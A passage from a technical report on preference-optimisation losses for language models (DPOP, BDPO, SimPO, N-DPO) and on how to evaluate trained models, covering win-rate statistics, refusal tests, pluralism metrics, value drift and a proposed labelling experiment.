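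**DPO-Positive (DPOP)** adds a penalty only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\big(m-k\max(0,-r_w)\big)$$

The paper that introduced it used $k=5$. DPOP discourages displacement but stops pulling the policy towards the chosen response once that response is back at its original probability. The policy can still reduce the loss mainly by suppressing the rejected response.

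**Bounded DPO (BDPO)**, Cho and colleagues' own method, limits how much the rejected response can contribute. It replaces the policy's probability for that response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BDPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(r_w-\beta\log\Big[\lambda\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+1-\lambda\Big]\Big)$$

With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, lowering the rejected response's probability can add at most 0.07 to the margin, even if that probability reaches zero. Any further increase has to come from raising the chosen response's probability. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, if the loss falls at every step, the chosen response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its original probability, which is half in this case.

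BDPO takes no longer to train than DPO: both take about six hours and ten minutes for the small Qwen model on UltraFeedback. But once a rejected response is a tenth as likely as before, BDPO only weakly lowers its probability further, which may not be enough to remove a dangerous answer. With a single hard label, the best BDPO policy still gives the chosen response a probability of 100%, so BDPO does not prevent overfitting.

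The worked pair makes the differences between these losses concrete. In the table, $\alpha=1$, $k=5$ and $\lambda=0.5$:

| Loss | Chosen up 2, rejected down 5 | Chosen down 1, rejected down 8 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.403 | 0.403 |
| IPO | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 58.403 | 61.403 |
| DPOP | 0.403 | 0.598 |
| BDPO | 0.568 | 0.709 |

DPO and IPO give both outcomes the same loss. The other losses are all lower for the first outcome, and BDPO's loss for the second is higher than the starting value of 0.693. The supervised term is large enough that it can easily outweigh the comparison between the responses.

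**Length normalisation** divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens. SimPO, the best-known example, also drops the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi give its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is a target margin. A long response no longer gains an advantage from its length alone, although the policy can still learn length as a style if labellers consistently prefer it. Dropping the reference model saves memory but removes the term that ties the policy to its starting point. Beta also needs a new value, since dividing by 200 tokens makes the differences about 200 times smaller. The loss no longer follows from the RLHF objective, which assigns rewards to whole answers.

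Im and colleagues combine length normalisation with a penalty on changes in the total probability of the pair. If $\bar\pi$ is a response's average probability per token (the geometric mean), the penalty is

$$\lambda\Big(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)^2$$

Any probability that the rejected response loses should then go to the chosen one rather than to answers outside the data. Adding the penalty to DPO gives N-DPO, and adding it to SimPO gives N-SimPO. In runs with Llama, N-DPO kept the chosen responses at about their original likelihood, mostly by reducing the extreme falls in single tokens. The penalty adds one more setting to tune.

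### Comparisons with similar tuning

A new loss can beat DPO simply because its inventors tuned it more carefully. Im and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing each method's settings in the same way, by win rate on the first version of AlpacaEval. They trained three models on UltraFeedback for one pass. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, and the change in general knowledge and reasoning scores, averaged over the three models:

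| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct (%) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (%) | OLMo-7B-SFT (%) | Change in general benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 | – |
| DPO | 23.7 | 21.7 | 9.0 | −2.5 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 | 25.0 | 9.9 | +0.9 |
| SimPO | 26.3 | 26.7 | 5.2 | −1.0 |
| N-SimPO | 26.1 | 25.5 | 8.7 | −1.5 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 20.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 | −0.2 |
| DPOP | 18.2 | 15.9 | 4.4 | +1.2 |

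N-DPO improved on DPO for every model, while SimPO did best on two and barely helped the third. DPOP preserved general ability but brought little or no gain in chat. The supervised term badly damaged Llama's answers, possibly because it trained the model to imitate UltraFeedback's chosen responses, many of which were worse than Llama's own. Imitation may be much more useful when a panel of experts writes the chosen responses.

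Cho and colleagues gave each method the same choice of learning rates and numbers of passes. They measured how well the models followed precise instructions on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts, and their accuracy on GSM8K:

| Method | IFEval, Qwen 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen 7B | GSM8K, Qwen 0.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
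| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

BDPO came first each time, but its lead over DPO on IFEval was less than two points. With 541 prompts, each score has a sampling error nearly that large, and Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once. The tuning was also not quite equal. They tried several values of BDPO's $\lambda$ on these two benchmarks and found that 0.5 worked best, but they fixed $\alpha$ at 1 and took the value for DPOP's penalty from the DPOP paper.

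BDPO's advantage was clearer when the models were deliberately overtrained on 640 pairs. Its KL divergence from the reference model was 177, compared with 240 for DPOP, 347 for DPO with a supervised term and 372 for DPO. It was also the only one of the four to solve the equation, although its working included a false line. The model with the supervised term wrote a string of meaningless fractions. This suggests that BDPO tolerates bad settings better, but the evidence is a single example from a very small model.

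The two sets of results disagree about the supervised term and DPOP, and each paper favours the method it proposes. They do not justify replacing DPO by default. A developer can start with DPO, a low learning rate and one pass over the data, then make one change in response to what the logs and answers show:

| Symptom | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen log-probability falls, but new answers are good | Benign displacement | Continue, and keep reading new answers |
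| The chosen log-probability falls and the model gives opposite advice or stops refusing | Pairs of very similar responses | Remove those pairs, or replace one response in each |
| The rejected log-probability plunges while the chosen one hardly moves | Rejected responses dominate the gradient | Lower the learning rate, then try BDPO |
| The held-out loss rises while the training loss falls | Overfitting to hard labels | Use fewer passes, or soft labels if pairs have several votes |
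| New answers improve, then become repetitive | Too many updates | Return to an earlier checkpoint |
| New answers keep getting longer | Chosen responses are usually longer | Balance lengths in the data, then try length normalisation |

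## Testing the trained model

A DPO run has succeeded if the trained model gives better answers to new prompts, keeps its general abilities, still refuses what it should refuse, and expresses the intended range of values. Testing this requires answers that the model writes itself, because the loss and pair accuracy that training software reports describe only responses already in the dataset.

### What loss and pair accuracy leave out

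Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. It is a poor guide to how well a model writes, even when measured on held-out pairs. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, the offline policies ranked more pairs correctly than the online ones but wrote worse answers.

Pair accuracy can also mislead a developer who is choosing a model to label the data. *AIR* (2025) compared two such models, which scored 94.3 and 84.0 on RewardBench, a test of how well a model ranks pairs. Training with DPO on the lower-scoring model's labels gave better results on every benchmark, by 1.4 points on average.

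Accuracy and loss don't show whether the model has stopped reflecting disagreement among labellers. If labellers split 70 to 30 on a pair, a margin of 0.85 fits that split best, but a margin of 8 also counts as correct. With hard labels, which record only the majority's choice, the margin of 8 also gives a lower loss.

### A fair comparison

A model trained with DPO is usually compared with the supervised model it started from. But if a developer has mixed an expert panel's pairs into a larger preference dataset, that comparison measures the effect of the whole mixture. To isolate the effect of the NADA expert pairs, Sencar and colleagues trained two models with DPO and left those pairs out of one model's training data.

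The test prompts should be new, and several people should write them. NADA's three team leads each wrote 50 after data collection ended. Six of the 150 closely rephrased a training prompt, which could have raised a win rate by at most two percentage points. Win rates depended far more on who wrote the prompts. The model with the expert SFT examples beat the baseline in 80% of judgements on one lead's prompts and in 33% on another's.

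Judges should not know which model wrote which answer, and the order of the two answers should be random. A model judge should see each pair in both orders, because Jha found that model judges often change their verdict when the order changes. If the verdict changes, the result should be recorded as a tie.

The results of a preference comparison should include ties. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a small blind comparison of a model before and after reinforcement learning. The human majority preferred the trained model on 50.7% of prompts and the original on 8.7%, while the majority of four model judges preferred them on 63.3% and 13.3%. Excluding undecided prompts would raise the trained model's share to 85% for the humans and 83% for the model judges, but it would hide how often there was no clear winner, which was on about 41% of prompts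 for the humans and 23% for the model judges.

NADA's judges could choose "tie" when both answers were good and "both fail" when both were useless. The "both fail" verdicts suggest that training on the expert pairs may have spoiled some acceptable answers. Two of the judges recorded 37 double failures between them when they compared the baseline with the model trained on the pairs. When they compared the baseline with the expert SFT model, which was trained without the pairs, they recorded a double failure on only three of those prompts and declared the expert SFT model the winner on 16. The third judge's double failures mostly recurred in the second comparison, and the judges were inconsistent enough that some of the change could be noise.

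Length also needs attention, as the NADA results showed. One remedy is to fit a simple model to the decisive comparisons:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{trained model wins})}{P(\text{baseline wins})}=a+b\,(\text{length of trained answer}-\text{length of baseline answer})$$

The trained model's estimated share of wins at equal length is then $\sigma(a)$. If the extra words describe a second point of view, this correction removes some of the improvement the developer wanted. Giving both models the same word limit avoids the problem.

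The judges of a trained model should not have written or labelled its preference pairs. *Preference Leakage* (2025) shows that model judges can favour models trained on data that the judge, or a related model, generated. Human judges can be affected by their role too. One NADA judge preferred an expert-trained model in 50% of cases on prompts from their own team and 21% on the others' prompts, while the other two judges showed the opposite pattern. These results are hard to interpret and are not evidence of simple favouritism.

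The choice of outside judges still matters. Since model judges lean slightly towards crowd preferences, they may underrate a model trained on expert labels.

### How many prompts the test needs

The NADA comparison that isolates the expert pairs shows how easily a test can be too small. The model trained on the pairs won 28.0% of judgements and the other model 20.9%, so the first model's share of decisive judgements was $28.0/48.9$, or 57.3%. Suppose that this is the true share. The number of independent decisive prompts needed to distinguish it from 50% is

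$$n=\left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+z_\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

For a one-sided 5% test, $z_\alpha=1.645$. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, $z_\beta=0.842$. With $p=0.573$, the answer is about 290. Many prompts end in a tie or a double failure, so the test has to start with more. The table assumes one judgement per prompt and NADA's rate of decisive judgements, 49%:

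| True share of decisive prompts won | Decisive prompts needed | Total prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 620 | 1,260 |
| 57.3% | 290 | 600 |
| 60% | 150 | 310 |
| 65% | 67 | 140 |

NADA had only 150 prompts in total. At the same rate, about 73 of them would be decisive, which gives roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a true share of 57.3%, so the non-significant result is weak evidence that the pairs did nothing. A two-sided test, which can also detect harm from the pairs, would need about 370 decisive prompts. Planning around an observed share is also optimistic, because the true share may be closer to 50%.

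Extra judges add less independent evidence than extra prompts, because they all judge the same prompts. The three NADA judges made 450 judgements, of which about 126 favoured the model trained on the pairs and 94 favoured the other model. Treating these judgements as independent would give a p-value of about 0.02. Sencar and colleagues instead took a majority vote on each prompt and obtained a p-value of 0.166. Their method is safer, but it discards the quarter of prompts on which no option won a majority. They could instead have resampled whole prompts, each with all its judgements, and checked how often the difference disappeared. This would use every judgement, but it would not show what a different set of judges would have preferred.

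### General ability and refusals

On 12 standard benchmarks in Arabic and English, adding the expert pairs to NADA's training raised ten scores, left one unchanged and lowered one by 0.4 points. This suggests that the added pairs did not harm the model's knowledge or reasoning. But these benchmarks measure the probability that a model assigns to answers supplied with the questions. A model could do well on them and still write repetitive or incoherent text, so a developer should also test tasks that require writing, such as solving a mathematics problem step by step or following detailed instructions.

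Sencar and colleagues did not report a separate test of refusals. Such a test needs unsafe requests that the model should refuse and harmless ones that resemble them. For example, a model should refuse to explain how to sabotage a father's brakes, but it can explain how a family might legally stop him from driving. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score if the test included only unsafe requests. Harmless requests also matter when testing questions of value, because NADA's experts found that some models refused or avoided questions they could have answered within the framework.

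The developer should decide before training how large a drop in performance would be acceptable, then check whether the test is large enough to rule out a bigger one. If a model correctly refuses all 200 unsafe requests in a test, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

### Tests for plural values

A test of pluralism has to match the form of pluralism the developer wants. The main outcome in the aggregation experiment by Ali and colleagues was lower toxicity, which does not measure any form of pluralism.

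If one answer is meant to set out all the reasonable views, the test should measure coverage. The benchmark used in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* groups people by their opinions on each question and measures how many groups an answer represents. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) applies the same idea to simulated lawmakers. Each lawmaker rates how well a text represents their perspective, and a faction counts as covered if its average rating is at least 3.75, roughly "mostly represented". Factions count equally, so neglecting a small one lowers the score as much as neglecting a large one. In one example, the factions have five, four, two and two members, and the text covers only the two largest. Its coverage is 0.5, although 9 of the 13 lawmakers belong to a covered faction.

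The wording of the rating question can change the result. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* explains that under the benchmark's original prompt, a model judge assesses whether a user would feel that the whole answer represents their view. This wording can favour a one-sided answer over a balanced one. Under the paper's revised prompt, the judge assesses whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the user's view.

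An answer can mention a value without treating it fairly. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) scored models on whether their answers to clinical dilemmas mentioned the values on each side, using physicians' choices as weights. The average score was 0.85, but an answer can earn full marks for a value it mentions only once, so the paper also measures emphasis. A neutral tone is not a substitute for coverage either. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that coverage and political neutrality are negatively correlated.

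The list of views should come from outside the labelling panel, so that the test can reveal views the panel overlooked. It could come from a survey or from public discussions, the source used by PluralEval, a benchmark described in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026). Every model should have the same word limit, because longer texts have room to cover more views.

If the aim is steerability, the developer can ask each question several times, naming a different perspective each time. People who hold each perspective then judge whether the answer represents it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* emphasises that a changed answer is not enough, because the model may be exaggerating the differences between groups. If possible, the developer should also test the model from before SFT. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models adapt poorly to examples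 in a prompt. In all ten comparisons of Gemma and Qwen models, the instruction-tuned version's probabilities were also less well calibrated than the pre-trained version's. The instruction-tuned models had been through several kinds of training, so the results do not show that DPO was responsible.

If the aim is to match a population, the test compares the model's distribution of answers, $P_M$, with the population's, $P_H$. A simple measure is the total variation distance:

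$$\mathrm{TV}(P_M,P_H)=\frac12\sum_y\big|P_M(y\mid x)-P_H(y\mid x)\big|$$

Suppose 70% of a population would recommend an assessment for the elderly father, 20% would take his keys and 10% would leave the decision to him. If the model gives these answers 97%, 2% and 1% of the time, the distance is $(0.27+0.18+0.09)/2=0.27$, which means 27% of the model's answers would have to change to match the population. A distance of zero is a perfect match. More variety is not always better, because a model that gave each answer a third of the time would be further away, at 0.37.

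The developer has to sample answers at the temperature users will get, since at temperature 0 the model almost always gives the same answer. Two random samples of 100 answers from the population in this example would differ by about 0.07 on average through chance alone. The developer can estimate this chance distance by comparing two halves of the human sample.

A model can match a population's overall preferences well and still make large errors within groups. In an example from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size prefer option A. A model that reverses the two groups' preferences matches the population perfectly, with 50% for each option, but its distance from each group's preferences is 0.6.

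Xu and colleagues suggest two other measures of distance, the KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance. The KL divergence from the population to the model is infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people give. The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart answers are, but someone has to define those distances first. For example, it could treat taking the keys as closer to an assessment than to leaving the decision to the father. Xu and colleagues also propose measuring the regret of minority groups.

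### Tracing values through training

A model's values can change before DPO begins. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured values at intermediate points in both SFT and preference training. They started with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with three to eight billion parameters. The test had 550 questions adapted from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and the death penalty. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. GPT-4o's classifications matched the researchers' in 92 of the 100 cases checked.

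Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the models' stances early in training. Fine-tuning the three-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, instead raised the average probability of a supportive stance by 0.15. Each shift matched the most common stance in the dataset, as about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. But in a sample of the neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals rather than balanced discussions, so a high neutral score does not necessarily indicate pluralism.

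The researchers then applied DPO, PPO or SimPO, using UltraFeedback or Anthropic's human-labelled conversations. They conclude that this training caused little or no change in values, which they attribute to the chosen and rejected responses taking similar stances. "Little or no change" is too strong for some of their results. On UltraFeedback, PPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27, both more than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

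To test what happens when the responses do differ in values, Bhatia and colleagues had a large Qwen model write a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the dataset the supportive responses were chosen, and in the other the opposing ones were. The table shows how much the preferred stance gained in the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat:

| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
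|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | Oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

DPO can clearly change a model's values when the responses in each pair express contrasting values. Bhatia and colleagues argue that it amplifies stances the model already leans towards but moves the model only part of the way towards others. That claim fits the results for immigration better than those for abortion, where whichever stance was labelled as preferred became dominant after DPO.

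The differences between the methods are harder to interpret, because the learning rate for DPO was 20 times the rate for PPO and SimPO. Some of DPO's larger effect may come from larger updates. Bhatia and colleagues also report that a smaller beta kept DPO closer to the reference model. In the DPO objective, a smaller beta should let the model move further from the reference, and they do not address the conflict.

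Developers should run the same value tests on the base model, the SFT model and the DPO model. If training on the SFT data has already removed a viewpoint, collecting more preference labels may not restore it, especially if both responses in each pair take the same position.

### An experiment with matched labels

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained otherwise identical models on expert and crowd labels for the same pairs. A direct test would have to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the number of labellers, because a small expert panel differs from a crowd in both.

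One design would recruit 35 subject experts and 35 members of the public, and have all of them label the same 2,000 pairs. Each group would form five panels of seven. The researchers could then build four kinds of dataset from the same votes:

| | Same seven people label every pair | Seven people drawn afresh from the 35 for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts** | Five expert panels | Five broad expert datasets |
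| **Members of the public** | Five lay panels | Five broad lay datasets |

Each pair in every dataset would have seven votes, stored as a soft label. Comparing the expert panels with the lay panels would show the effect of expertise, and comparing the lay panels with the broad lay datasets would show the effect of drawing on more people. Most developers care about the difference between expert panels and broad lay datasets, which combines both effects. A pool of 35 is small for a crowd, but a random sample of that size would miss a view held by 15% of people only 0.3% of the time.

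Half the pairs could contain a response with a factual error, and the other half could contain two accurate responses with different recommendations. The starting model, or people outside both groups, should write all the responses so that authorship does not reveal the label. All 20 models would start from the same checkpoint and use the same settings. Comparing the five models of each kind would show how much the results depend on the particular panel or draw, which an experiment with a single panel cannot show.

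Each labeller should judge some pairs twice so that the researchers can measure consistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing highly inconsistent labellers reversed the majority's judgement of harm on 18.6% of prompts. If members of the public were less consistent than experts, a difference between the models could come from careless or unstable answers instead of different values. The researchers should analyse the results with and without the inconsistent labellers, because excluding them might remove some sincere views.

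Outside specialists would count factual errors in the trained models' answers, and a separate survey of the intended users would show which views they hold and how common each view is. Judges from both populations would compare the answers blind. If expertise mainly helps with facts, both kinds of expert-trained model should make fewer errors. If breadth preserves values, the models trained on broad datasets should match the survey more closely, and the panel-trained models should vary more from one panel to the next. The runs should include at least two values of beta, such as 0.1 and 1, because at the smaller value all the models might give the majority's answer, which would hide a real difference between the labels.

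The labelling would take about 2,300 hours at a minute per vote. Researchers could run a pilot without new labelling by using MultiPref, in which experts and crowd workers have already labelled the same comparisons. They could train one model on each group's labels. To measure the effect of chance, they could also train models on labels shuffled between the groups. But most of MultiPref's comparisons were not designed to contrast values, so if the expert and crowd models turned out alike, researchers would learn little about contested questions.
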